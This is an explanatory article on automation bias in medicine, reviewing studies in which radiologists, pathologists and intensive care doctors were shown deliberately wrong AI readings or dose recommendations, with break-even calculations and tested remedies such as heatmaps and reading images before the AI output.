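# Clinicians who must catch AI errors they may not recognise

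## What clinicians are asked to catch

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, estimate which patients will deteriorate, recommend treatment and draft notes. Usually a clinician sees the output first and can reject it. Regulators rely on this human oversight, or "clinician in the loop", which requires that a person can understand, check and overrule what an AI system produces. How much it protects patients depends on how many AI errors a clinician can recognise, and some kinds are far easier to recognise than others.

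In an ordinary thyroid examination, an endocrinologist looks at a nodule by ultrasound and judges it a benign cyst, but an AI tool marks it as highly suspicious for cancer. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, uses this case to argue that accepting the AI's output and overriding it both carry risk. If the doctor accepts the output and the AI is wrong, the result is a false positive (a disease reported but absent), and the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. An override is any decision to reject or change what the AI recommended, whether the AI was right or wrong. Here, the doctor who overrides has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify forgoing the biopsy. If the AI was right, the override leaves a false negative (a disease present but missed), treatment starts late, and the doctor may be liable for the delay.

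When the doctor's reading and the AI's disagree, one of them is wrong, but the disagreement gives little clue as to which. *The human variable* (2026), a commentary on a trial of AI in thyroid ultrasound, points out that diagnostic performance in these examinations varies widely with the operator's experience and scanning technique.

Overriding the AI is not the cautious default either. On some complex medical reasoning tasks, AI systems working alone can outperform people with access to the same systems, according to *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), although such tasks fall well short of real practice. Those people may be rejecting correct advice, or they may just be prompting the system badly. Sánchez (2026) considers both explanations untested in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning.

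The thyroid tool is an image reader, which marks or classifies what a scan shows. A risk score gives a number, such as the chance that a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers commonly grade a risk score by its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Treatment recommenders propose a drug or a dose, or warn about a prescription. Large language models (LLMs), text-producing systems such as those behind ChatGPT, draft notes and messages and suggest diagnoses. Any of these tools can mark an output with a confidence signal, which shows how likely that output is to be correct; without the signal, reliable and unreliable outputs look alike.

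Toro-Tobon notes that regulators treat radiology AI as medical device software, but that the risk scores in emergency departments and the language models in primary care often escape regulation. AHRQ, the US federal agency for healthcare quality research, describes the resulting change in clinical work as a move from decision-maker to reviewer, with the clinician as the "final filter".

### Four kinds of error

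Clinicians catch some AI errors and miss others, so it is useful to ask what a clinician would need in order to notice an error.

Sometimes clinicians already have the evidence of an error in front of them. An electrocardiograph prints its automated interpretation next to the heart tracing, so a doctor who can read a tracing can check the interpretation against it. Yet *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, reports a study in which clinicians accepted the machine's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) in a quarter of cases. In 10%, the mistake led to unneeded heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

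An omission is harder to catch because nothing on the page looks wrong. In *LLM-assisted medical documentation*, Satheakeerthy, Jesudason and colleagues (2025) had a language model complete the plans in 20 unfinished eye-clinic notes. For one glaucoma patient, the medical officer had restarted two anti-inflammatory eye drops, continued all the glaucoma medicines and set a review in four weeks. The model's plan was "Continue. Monitor response." Those words could all appear in a good note, so a reviewer would notice the missing drops only by working out independently what the plan should contain, which is most of the work the tool was supposed to save.

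Clinicians are also asked to catch plausible claims that lie beyond their knowledge. *Black Box Warning* gives the example of an LLM that recommends starting HIV treatment too early in a patient who also has a cryptococcal (fungal) infection. Prompt treatment is the usual rule in HIV, so the advice looks like good practice to anyone who has not learned the exception. An infectious disease specialist might spot the error at once, but a generalist could read the advice carefully and still approve it. Satheakeerthy and colleagues worry about similar cases in eye care, such as a six-month review for a glaucoma patient who takes the drops unreliably and needs to come back in three months, or advice that was once standard but is now out of date. Both papers present these as anticipated errors. The eye-clinic pilot mostly found obvious ones, such as an instruction to "continue" a laser procedure.

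The last kind of error is visible only across many patients. A doctor can learn that one sepsis alert was false, but somebody has to count over thousands of admissions to learn that most of the model's alerts are false, or that it misses most sepsis. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, and Sánchez argues that they cannot judge how well a score performs over a whole population. Closer attention at the bedside, which helps with the electrocardiogram, does not help them catch this kind of error.

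### Automation bias

The electrocardiogram case is the puzzling one, because the doctors had what they needed to catch the error. What went wrong is usually called automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it.

The idea comes from aviation. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, had airline-type pilots fly scenarios in highly computerised cockpits and described the bias as the use of automated cues in place of vigilant information seeking. They divided its results into commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong prompt, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid stayed silent. (Their "omission error" is the operator's failure. An omission in an AI output is the gap that sets it up.)

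*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, measured how often people missed events that a computerised aid failed to announce and how often they followed its wrong directives. Eighty undergraduates worked a simple flight simulation, steering with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map and pressed buttons in response to certain events. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka told this group that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

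The students who used the aid thought it was about 81% reliable in announcing events, when it was actually 94% reliable. They followed it anyway, so blind faith doesn't explain their behaviour very well. Professional pilots behaved in much the same way. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) recounts a simulator trial in which virtually all of them shut down an engine in response to a false fire message, then stated in a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

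Skitka also tested remedies, with 144 students working alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member made no difference, and neither did putting the word "Verify" beside each directive. Students told that they *must* verify every directive still followed an average of 3.31 of six wrong ones, not reliably fewer than the 3.84 among students told only that they could. Explaining the bias to students lowered the number to 2.59 but had no effect on omission errors.

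*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports the same pattern in a medical task. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than they did with no alert system, apparently because they took the lack of an alert to mean the prescription was safe.

Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. This looks to me like reliance on advice in general, with automation as one source of that advice. Skitka concluded that automation bias is unique to automated settings, but her comparison group had no helper of any kind. The practical problem for a hospital is the same either way, except that one AI product can give the same bad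 advice in every ward at once.

### Rare errors, time pressure and fluent text

People who write about AI oversight commonly name three conditions that make checking harder, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Of the things that make AI errors hard to catch, rarity has been studied the longest. Drawing on decades of research on human-automation interaction, AHRQ describes automation complacency, the tendency to monitor automated systems poorly, especially highly reliable ones. It warns that clinicians who rarely meet an error may grow less vigilant and miss the few that occur. The older research doesn't measure how steeply a doctor's vigilance falls as a clinical AI improves.

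AHRQ is fairly confident that time pressure worsens over-reliance, but the direct evidence is more mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. Half of the patches in each round had a time limit. Wrong AI advice overturned initially correct estimates at a rate of about 7%. The time limit did not raise that rate, but it did make the resulting errors larger. In earlier studies outside medicine, which Rosbach and colleagues review, some people relied on automation more when hurried and others relied on it less.

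Their experiment also shows how an AI's error can affect the final answer even when the expert doesn't fully accept it. Suppose a pathologist first estimates I, the AI advises A, and the pathologist's final answer is F. A standard measure, the weight of advice, is (F − I)/(A − I), which is 0 when the expert ignores the AI and 1 when the expert adopts its answer. In an invented example, an expert who starts at 30%, sees 50% and settles on 40% has a weight of 0.5. If 30% was right, the expert has rejected the AI's figure but is still ten percentage points too high. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's figure counted for nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate, and for more under time pressure.

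Confident, well-made prose may well convey more certainty than its content deserves. Sánchez considers this concern plausible but found no study that tested it directly, so it remains conjecture for now. He offers a second hypothesis that does not seem to depend on style: a doctor can easily check a flagged spot on a scan by looking at it, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. If so, LLM output would take a lot of work to verify even if it were badly written.

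### When a fallible AI still helps

An AI that makes errors may still be better than no AI. Skitka's aided students scored 88.67 out of 100 overall, compared with 83.68 for the unaided ones, because the aid was right often enough to outweigh the errors it led aided students to make.

A short calculation gives the point at which that stops being true. Let p be the AI's error rate, a the clinician's accuracy when the AI is right, and b the clinician's accuracy when it is wrong. Let u be unaided performance, the clinician's accuracy on the same cases with no AI output available. Aided accuracy is then

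(1 − p)a + pb

which equals a − p(a − b). Provided that a is greater than b, this beats u only while

p < (a − u)/(a − b).

As an invented example, suppose aided clinicians are right in 90% of cases when the AI is right (a = 0.90) and 40% when it is wrong (b = 0.40), while unaided clinicians are right in 80% (u = 0.80). The break-even error rate is then 0.10/0.50, or 20%. If the AI errs in 10% of cases, aided clinicians get 850 of 1,000 patients right and unaided clinicians get 800. But in the 100 cases where the AI is wrong, aided clinicians fail 60 patients, whereas unaided clinicians would have failed about 20. Average accuracy improves, yet about 40 patients get a wrong answer that they would not have got from an unaided clinician. The calculation also counts all errors equally, although a missed cancer and an unnecessary biopsy are not equally harmful.

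Skitka's averages provide a real example. The aid in her study was wrong on 12 events in 100. Students who used it got 94% of the other 88 right and 47% of those 12, which puts the break-even rate, the error rate at which the aid stops improving overall accuracy, at about 23%. This is slightly too high, because the 12 events happened to be easy for students without the aid. Correcting for that lowers it to about 20%, still well above the aid's actual error rate of 12%.

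The weak point in the formula is the assumption that a and b stay fixed as p changes. If people check less when errors are rare, b falls as the AI gets better. In the invented example, halving the error rate from 10% to 5% raises aided accuracy from 85% to 87.5% if b stays at 0.40. If b drops to 0.10 because people check less, accuracy rises only to 86%, and most of the benefit of the better model is lost.

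Unaided performance can change too. Deskilling is the loss of a skill after a clinician has done the task with automated help for a while. If u falls from 0.80 to 0.75, the break-even rate rises from 20% to 30%, so the AI looks more worthwhile because the clinicians have got worse.

To estimate b, researchers generally plant wrong AI outputs and see whether clinicians catch them. These planted errors mislead even very experienced readers. They are much more common in experiments than real errors are in practice, which may keep participants unusually alert, but the lack of a real patient may make them careless. Nobody knows how far these two effects cancel out, so a measured b is a rough guide to what happens on a ward.

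## Radiologists shown wrong AI readings

AI errors are easy to plant in radiology studies. Researchers can take old images for which a biopsy or later scans have settled the diagnosis, attach any AI reading they choose, and show the same image to the same radiologist months apart, with and without the reading. They can then measure two quantities in the break-even calculation, unaided accuracy (u) and accuracy when the AI is wrong (b).

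The work began with computer-aided detection (CAD), older software that marks suspicious spots on a scan. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) followed up a UK trial of CAD in breast screening to see how wrong output affected readers' decisions. When CAD failed to mark a cancer, readers using it reported cancer 21% of the time. A separate group without CAD did so 46% of the time, according to *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023). The two groups had different readers, so some of the gap may come from the readers rather than the software.

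### How far wrong advice moves a reader

Two experiments published in 2023 measured how wrong AI readings affected radiologists who thought they were testing new AI products. The researchers made up the AI outputs, so the results show how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, but not how often current systems err.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that classifies breast images by how suspicious they look and guides the patient's next steps. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the AI, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The researchers grouped the radiologists by experience, with group averages of 2.8, 5.4 and 15.2 years, according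 to the radiology news site AuntMinnie in *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023).

The least experienced readers chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right and for 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% in the middle group and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The gap between a near-beginner and someone with 15 years of practice was therefore fewer than three percentage points with correct suggestions, but about 26 points with wrong ones. A hospital that looked only at cases the AI got right would have little idea which of its readers could still choose the right category when the AI was wrong.

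Every mammogram came with an AI suggestion, so the experiment did not measure unaided performance, and there is no way to tell how much of the drop in accuracy came from being misled and how much from losing the help of a correct answer. For example, if the least experienced readers would have scored 50% alone, correct advice raised their score by 30 points and wrong advice lowered it by 30. A wrong category is also not necessarily a missed cancer, since it may be one step off on the scale.

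Bernstein and colleagues showed six radiologists the same 90 chest radiographs in four sessions at least a month apart. For each image, the radiologist decided whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer, but the radiologists didn't know the proportion. The first session had no AI. In the other three, a label reading "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of the image and the experimenter read it aloud. A thoracic radiologist on the team had chosen all the labels. Of these, 78 were right, four were "Normal" for a patient with cancer, and eight were "Abnormal" for a patient without it. The experimenter told the radiologists that each program had an AUC above 0.85, and the invented labels did have an AUC of 0.87.

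The three AI sessions differed in two ways. In one, the experimenter told the readers that nobody would keep the AI result. In the other two the result would stay on file, and in one of these a box also marked the suspect region whenever the label was "Abnormal". The error rates on the 12 planted images were:

| Session | Cancers missed (4 images labelled "Normal") | False positives (8 images labelled "Abnormal") |
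|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result not kept, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The left-hand column is more striking. Working alone, these radiologists missed almost none of the four cancers, so they were able to recognise them on the images. A single wrong word from the AI in the corner made them miss between a fifth and a third.

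The experiment was small, though. Bernstein and colleagues excluded one radiologist who guessed that the researchers might be studying the readers' own behaviour. The miss rates therefore rest on five readers and four images, or 20 readings per session, so a rate of 33% is six or seven readings. The experimenter had also told the readers that every patient was a smoker aged 55 to 75, and even without AI they sent about half of the eight cancer-free patients for a scan (51.4%, confidence interval 19.4% to 82.3%). Readers in an ordinary clinic, where most chest films show no cancer, would presumably start from a much lower false-positive rate, and the experiment can't show how much a false "Abnormal" would raise that rate.

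### False marks and missing marks

More recent studies have used real AI products and collected cases the products got wrong. Their results differ depending on whether the AI marked something harmless or failed to mark something dangerous.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with and once without marks from software that detects aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. They picked the scans from a Munich practice that routinely uses the software. On 10 of them, the software had marked at least one aneurysm that was not there. The radiologists rated whether each stretch of artery had an aneurysm, from "certainly not present" to "certainly present".

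The three least experienced readers were trainees with a year or less in neuroradiology. Without the AI, they gave the falsely marked spots the lowest rating in 19 of 30 readings. With the AI, they did so in seven, and they recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times instead of nine. The three board-certified neuroradiologists gave the lowest rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI, and they recommended an MRI six times with it instead of eight. The readers with intermediate experience moved slightly towards the AI's readings, but chance could explain the difference.

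The same software also helped the trainees find all of the real aneurysms, up from 69% when they worked alone. Their specificity, the share of aneurysm-free patients they correctly cleared, fell from 81% to 66%, although with so few readings the fall could be due to chance.

Kim and colleagues tested only false marks. In comments afterwards, many of the readers trusted that the makers had tuned the software to miss very little and showed little concern about aneurysms it might have left unmarked.

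*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested that trust in breast screening. Ten readers from England's NHS screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with a commercial AI product that marked suspicious regions and gave each a score out of 100. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had failed to mark. Without AI, the median reader found 71% of those cancers, or about 10 of the 14. With AI, the median fell to 39%, or five to six cancers. *The message matters*, a paper on the wording of computer-aided detection (CAD) advice, cites several earlier laboratory search experiments in which people missed more cancers when a CAD system failed to highlight them than when they had no CAD system.

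Readers did better with the AI on normal mammograms that it had wrongly marked, correctly clearing 39% of them compared with 21% unaided. AuntMinnie describes one such case in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The AI placed three marks on a healthy woman's images, two with scores of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers reported a false finding when they worked alone, but only two did after seeing the marks. A score of 35 out of 100 may have reassured readers about a spot that had worried them. If so, the two results have a common cause, which is that readers became less suspicious wherever the AI gave a low score or no mark. This would have helped the healthy women and harmed the ones with unmarked cancers. Taib and colleagues did not test that explanation. The AI round also always came second, so some of the change could come from reading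 the cases again.

Cameras tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers that the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) per second, compared with 0.47 when unaided. On the false marks, each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, a commentary on training in AuntMinnieEurope, the Milan radiologist Filippo Pesapane uses the gaze data to argue that readers missed cancers because their visual search had contracted. That seems too strong, because the fixation rate fell by only about 6%, while the share of cancers found fell by almost half. Averages over a whole mammogram might hide a bigger change around the tumour, but it is just as possible that readers looked at the tumour and persuaded themselves it was not cancer.

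An AI can have these effects and still help radiologists find more cancers overall. Suppose it marks 90 of every 100 cancers, and readers' detection rate falls by 32 percentage points on the 10 it leaves unmarked. They miss about three more of those cancers, but make up for them if the marks raise their detection of the other 90 by just under four points. Taib and colleagues deliberately included many AI errors in their test (the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers), so they couldn't measure that balance. In another eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, and were more accurate with a real AI than without it. They also gave more of their attention to suspicious areas, according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). In a large Swedish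 screening trial, as Sánchez recounts, readers with AI support found more cancers than readers without it.

### When experience protects

The most experienced readers in the mammogram experiment misread more than half of the wrongly labelled images, while the neuroradiologists in Munich ignored the false marks. There were only five readers in one group and three in the other, so the difference could be due to chance. The answer key may also have favoured the neuroradiologists, because two senior neuroradiologists decided which marks were false, and readers tend to agree with people who share their training. The more definitive test, an X-ray of the arteries with injected dye, was available for only one patient.

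The tasks also differed in how well readers could check the AI against the images, which probably matters. The false marks in the aneurysm study fell on normal anatomy, such as a loop in a vessel or the small funnel where a branch leaves an artery. Specialists have seen many of these, and the readers could rebuild the scan in three dimensions to view the spot from another side, so anyone who knew what to look for could find the answer in the scan. Bernstein's readers had one frontal film, with no side view or patient history, and often could not have settled from it whether a faint shadow was a tumour. They had between one and 14 years of experience, and false labels swayed them strongly. BI-RADS ratings can be similarly hard to settle, because neighbouring categories differ by degree. Experience still helped with those ratings when the AI overstated the suspicion of cancer. On Dratsch's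 measure of how strongly readers followed suggestions that were too high, the least experienced group scored 4.0 and the most experienced 1.2.

When the AI fails to mark a cancer, an experienced reader has no spot to inspect and reject, so the only defence is to search the whole image as thoroughly as if the AI were not there. The NHS readers had a median of 14 years in the job and still missed nearly half of the unmarked cancers they would have found alone. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that Paola Clauser, who wrote an editorial on the study, drew the same contrast between good judgement on false marks and automation bias on missing ones. Taib and colleagues had no comparison group of beginners, who may do even worse.

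Those readers had long experience with mammograms but very little with AI. Months of daily use might teach a radiologist where an AI product tends to fail. But Clauser worries that radiologists used to good performance will overlook a decline after a software update to the AI or the mammography machine.

Other 2026 studies find that seniority helps, but by widely varying amounts. In an experiment in Milan led by Pesapane and described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the two least experienced of six breast radiologists followed wrong advice in 25 of 60 cases (41.7%), and the two most experienced in 18 of 60 (30.0%). *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology trainees at two levels of training, reports a far larger protective effect, with an odds ratio of 0.09. However, those trainees read written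 case descriptions, and much of a radiologist's expertise lies in interpreting images.

### Boxes, heatmaps and deleted results

If experience only partly protects radiologists from wrong AI readings, a hospital might change how the AI's output appears. Bernstein and colleagues tested two such changes, and both seemed to help.

In the session with boxes around suspect regions, readers missed 20.7% of the wrongly labelled cancers, compared with 33.0% without boxes (p = 0.04). The boxes did not mark these four cancers, because a box appeared only on images labelled "Abnormal" and these were labelled "Normal". Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images saved readers effort, which they could then spend searching the images without one. A simpler explanation is familiarity, because the box session always came last, after every reader had seen each radiograph three times. The improvement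 also amounts to only two or three cancers in 20 readings. False positives fell from 86.0% to 80.5% with boxes. The paper lists this decrease among its key points, although it was not statistically significant.

The second change was to tell readers that the AI result would not stay in the patient's file. That lowered false positives from 86.0% to 80.5% (p = 0.03), or about two readings in 40, and had no clear effect on missed cancers. Session order is less of a concern here, because three of the five readers had the "kept" session first and the other two had the "not kept" session first. Bernstein and colleagues assume that agreeing with the AI feels like the safe option when any disagreement will be on record. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study described this pressure, saying they would feel compelled to follow up a mark they doubted because of the possible legal consequences. The readers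 of the chest radiographs faced no risk of being sued, so the effect may well be larger in a real hospital.

If the AI's result is deleted and a patient's cancer comes to light a year later, nobody can find out whether the AI missed it first. The experiment was not designed to measure this drawback. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch proposed making radiologists feel accountable for their own decisions, but a record that shows only their disagreements with an AI could make them feel accountable for disagreeing with it. He also suggested showing how probable each output is and teaching readers how the system reasons. He had not tested any of these three remedies.

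Heatmaps are a more elaborate version of the box, colouring the parts of an image that contributed most to the AI's output. In the Milan experiment, six radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI advice, then with AI advice and a heatmap. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category. When the AI's advice came before the radiologist's own reading, the radiologists followed the wrong recommendation in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%), compared with 32 of 180 (17.8%) with a heatmap.

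A halving is a large effect, but there are two reasons to doubt that a hospital would see it. First, the heatmap round came last, as the box session did. Second, the heatmaps seem to have come from the real AI, and the researchers changed only the category beside them. If so, a reader could have noticed that the two didn't match. When an AI makes a real error, the heatmap and the wrong answer come from the same calculation, so the heatmap may look consistent with the mistake.

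Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used real AI errors. Their AI had done well in laboratory tests but badly on hospital images, and it was right on only 12 of the study's 21 limb X-ray examinations. They showed 94 radiographers and radiography students the images first, then a heatmap, then the AI's verdict with a percentage confidence. The feedback generally improved accuracy, but not on the examinations where the AI was wrong, so the heatmap and confidence percentage were not enough to make this AI's mistakes harmless. The study had no group that saw the verdict without them, and such a group might have done worse.

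### Reading the image before the AI's output

Another remedy is to show the same AI display later, after the radiologist has read the image and committed to an answer.

For half of the altered cases in the Milan experiment, radiologists saw the AI's advice only after their first reading. In 61 of these 180 cases (33.9%), they gave up a correct first answer for the AI's wrong one. That is hardly better than the 36.1% who followed the wrong advice when it came first. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a reader who sees the advice first may arrive at the same wrong category independently, whereas one who abandons a correct answer has clearly been swayed. If anything, this makes the 33.9% more worrying.

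*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that people missed fewer cancers overall, with no more false alarms, when they searched mammograms before seeing CAD marks than when the marks were present from the start. Those who searched first could confirm or change their answer once the marks appeared. These results suggest that knowing the marks were coming did not make people skimp on the first search, a concern raised earlier about this approach. However, people who searched first benefited less from correct marks. They missed 11% of the cancers that CAD had correctly marked, compared with 6% for people who saw the marks from the start.

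The two experiments may differ because the computer gave the CAD users a place to look at again but gave the Milan readers only a category. That would fit Sánchez's hypothesis that a flagged spot is easier to check than a proposed diagnosis. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study of radiology trainees, found that some changed a BI-RADS rating after seeing AI output because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason was trust in the AI.

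Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* that readers in the Swedish screening trial also looked at each mammogram without the AI's marks first. This order is therefore workable in a busy programme, but it gives up some of the time AI can save. In the aneurysm study, where readers had to look at the AI's marks first, the average reading took 136 seconds instead of 179. A radiologist who completes a full search before seeing any marks can't expect to save all 43 seconds, and some of the saving may have come from searching less.

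## Intensive care doctors given unsafe dose recommendations

Intensive care doctors who choose a dose for a patient with sepsis usually can't find out afterwards whether another dose would have worked better, whereas a biopsy can show that a radiologist misread a scan. Doctors generally start by giving fluid into a vein to raise the blood pressure. If that isn't enough, they add a vasopressor, a drug that tightens the blood vessels. More than 40% of the patients who need both die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020), and doctors still disagree about the right balance between the two.

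Researchers at Imperial College London have built an experimental system, the AI Clinician, that learned from past patient records to recommend doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. A doctor supervising such a system would have to recognise a dangerous dose without a correct answer to check it against. The same group built a mock intensive care room to test how well doctors can do this.

### Six simulated patients

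In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) sent 38 intensive care doctors on a simulated ward round, one at a time. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis. The room had a mannequin to examine, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart, a handover note and a researcher playing the bedside nurse.

The doctor first assessed the patient and chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline (the vasopressor) for the next hour. They also rated their confidence and said whether they would like a senior colleague's opinion, or a second opinion if they were already senior. Then a large screen showed the AI's doses with four explanations. The doctor said how far they agreed, chose doses again and said again whether they would like another opinion. Finally, the researchers asked whether the doctor would stop the AI's doses if the patient were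 about to receive them automatically. They had explained beforehand that a doctor might disagree with a dose without considering it a threat to the patient.

The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves, without a real AI. Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, meaning an extreme overdose or underdose of one or both treatments. One unsafe recommendation was a steep increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high. The recommendation for the first patient was always safe, so that the doctors could build some trust. The researchers told the doctors the AI had done well on past records but nobody had yet tested it on new patients. The doctors judged 228 recommendations in total, of which 76 were unsafe.

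### How many unsafe doses got through

The doctors stopped 63 of the 76 unsafe recommendations (83%, 95% confidence interval 75% to 91%) and 44 of the 152 safe ones (29%, 95% confidence interval 21% to 37%).

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure for unsafe recommendations, 92%, because it includes cases in which the doctor did not stop the AI but asked for a senior opinion. Festor and colleagues assume these requests would probably have led to a rejection. The abstract compares the 92% with 29% for safe recommendations, which counts only outright stops. Doctors also asked for a senior opinion after 36% of the safe recommendations, so including those requests would raise the 29% to somewhere between 36% and 65%, depending on how often the same doctor both stopped the AI and asked for an opinion. It is fairer to compare 83% with 29%, since both count only outright stops.

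The AI also led doctors to change at least one of the doses they prescribed after 46% of its recommendations. Noradrenaline doses shifted by an average of 0.01 micrograms per kilogram per minute after a safe recommendation and 0.08 after an unsafe one. For comparison, in a companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), doctors' initial doses differed from the group's mean by an average of 0.04.

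Festor and colleagues found no significant difference in the weight doctors gave to safe and unsafe recommendations, measured as the fraction of the distance they moved from their own estimate towards the AI's. An extreme dose is further from the doctor's estimate, so the same weight produces a larger change. In an invented example, a doctor who starts at 0.20 and moves a fifth of the way towards the AI ends at 0.21 if it recommends 0.25, but at 0.30 if it recommends 0.70. The averages don't show whether the doctors who stopped the AI also moved like this, or whether a few who accepted its doses account for most of the shift. Fluid doses instead moved more after safe recommendations, by 80 ml an hour compared with 40 after unsafe ones.

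### Asking a senior colleague

Doctors with less than five years in intensive care stopped 79% of the unsafe recommendations, and more experienced doctors stopped 83%. The difference could easily be due to chance. Junior doctors wanted another opinion much more often than senior doctors, in 70% of cases compared with 28%. With those requests included, juniors stopped or referred 94% of the unsafe recommendations and seniors 91%.

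The percentages imply that each group failed to stop about seven unsafe recommendations. The juniors referred five of their seven to someone else, and the seniors referred three. Asking for help therefore made up for the juniors' slightly lower stopping rate, assuming the colleague would have given the right answer.

The simulation didn't test whether senior colleagues would catch the unsafe recommendations referred to them, because no senior colleague ever replied. The best available guess is that they would do as well as the senior doctors in the study, who stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations. They would then catch about six of the seven or so that doctors referred without stopping, and the overall catch rate would be about 91%.

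Even this may be optimistic, because it assumes that the colleague assesses the patient independently. A senior doctor might instead hear about the case by phone, along with the AI's dose and the junior doctor's opinion of it. *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* (2026) warns that agreement between a doctor and a language model is not independent confirmation when both reason from the same data and assumptions. The same is surely true of two doctors. In Skitka's flight simulation, students working in pairs followed wrong directives about as often as students working alone.

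Extra requests for help may not burden senior staff much. Doctors wanted another opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any AI output, 57% after an unsafe recommendation and 36% after a safe one, so the total would hardly change if unsafe recommendations were rare. But asking took almost no effort in the simulation, where the doctor only had to say yes. A junior doctor on a night shift might have to wake someone up, and would probably ask less often. Festor and colleagues suggest that some tools may be suitable for junior doctors only if those doctors have access to senior advice.

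Colleagues can also persuade doctors to accept unsafe recommendations. In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind about stopping the AI. Thirty-six of the 38 doctors kept to their decision. The other two, both junior, first stopped an unsafe recommendation, then agreed to let it through. Festor and colleagues think a short briefing on the technology's benefits, its limits and the legal position could have prevented this, though they didn't test one. Thirty-eight doctors are too few to give a reliable rate, and a consultant making the same arguments as the nurse might well have persuaded more of the juniors.

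### A thousand recommendations

In the simulation, one recommendation in three was unsafe. A hospital probably wouldn't buy a system with that error rate, so it helps to apply the same stopping rates to a safer one.

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are unsafe. Doctors who stop 83% of the unsafe ones catch 41 or 42 and miss eight or nine. If they also stop 29% of the 950 safe ones, or about 276, then only about 13% of the roughly 317 recommendations they stop are unsafe. The table compares this with the mix of safe and unsafe recommendations in the simulation, and with an AI that makes 20 unsafe recommendations in 1,000.

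| Unsafe recommendations per 1,000 | Unsafe, stopped | Unsafe, let through | Safe, stopped | Share of stops that concern an unsafe dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 333 (as in the simulation) | 276 | 57 | 193 | 59% |
| 50 | 41–42 | 8–9 | 276 | 13% |
| 20 | 17 | 3 | 284 | 6% |

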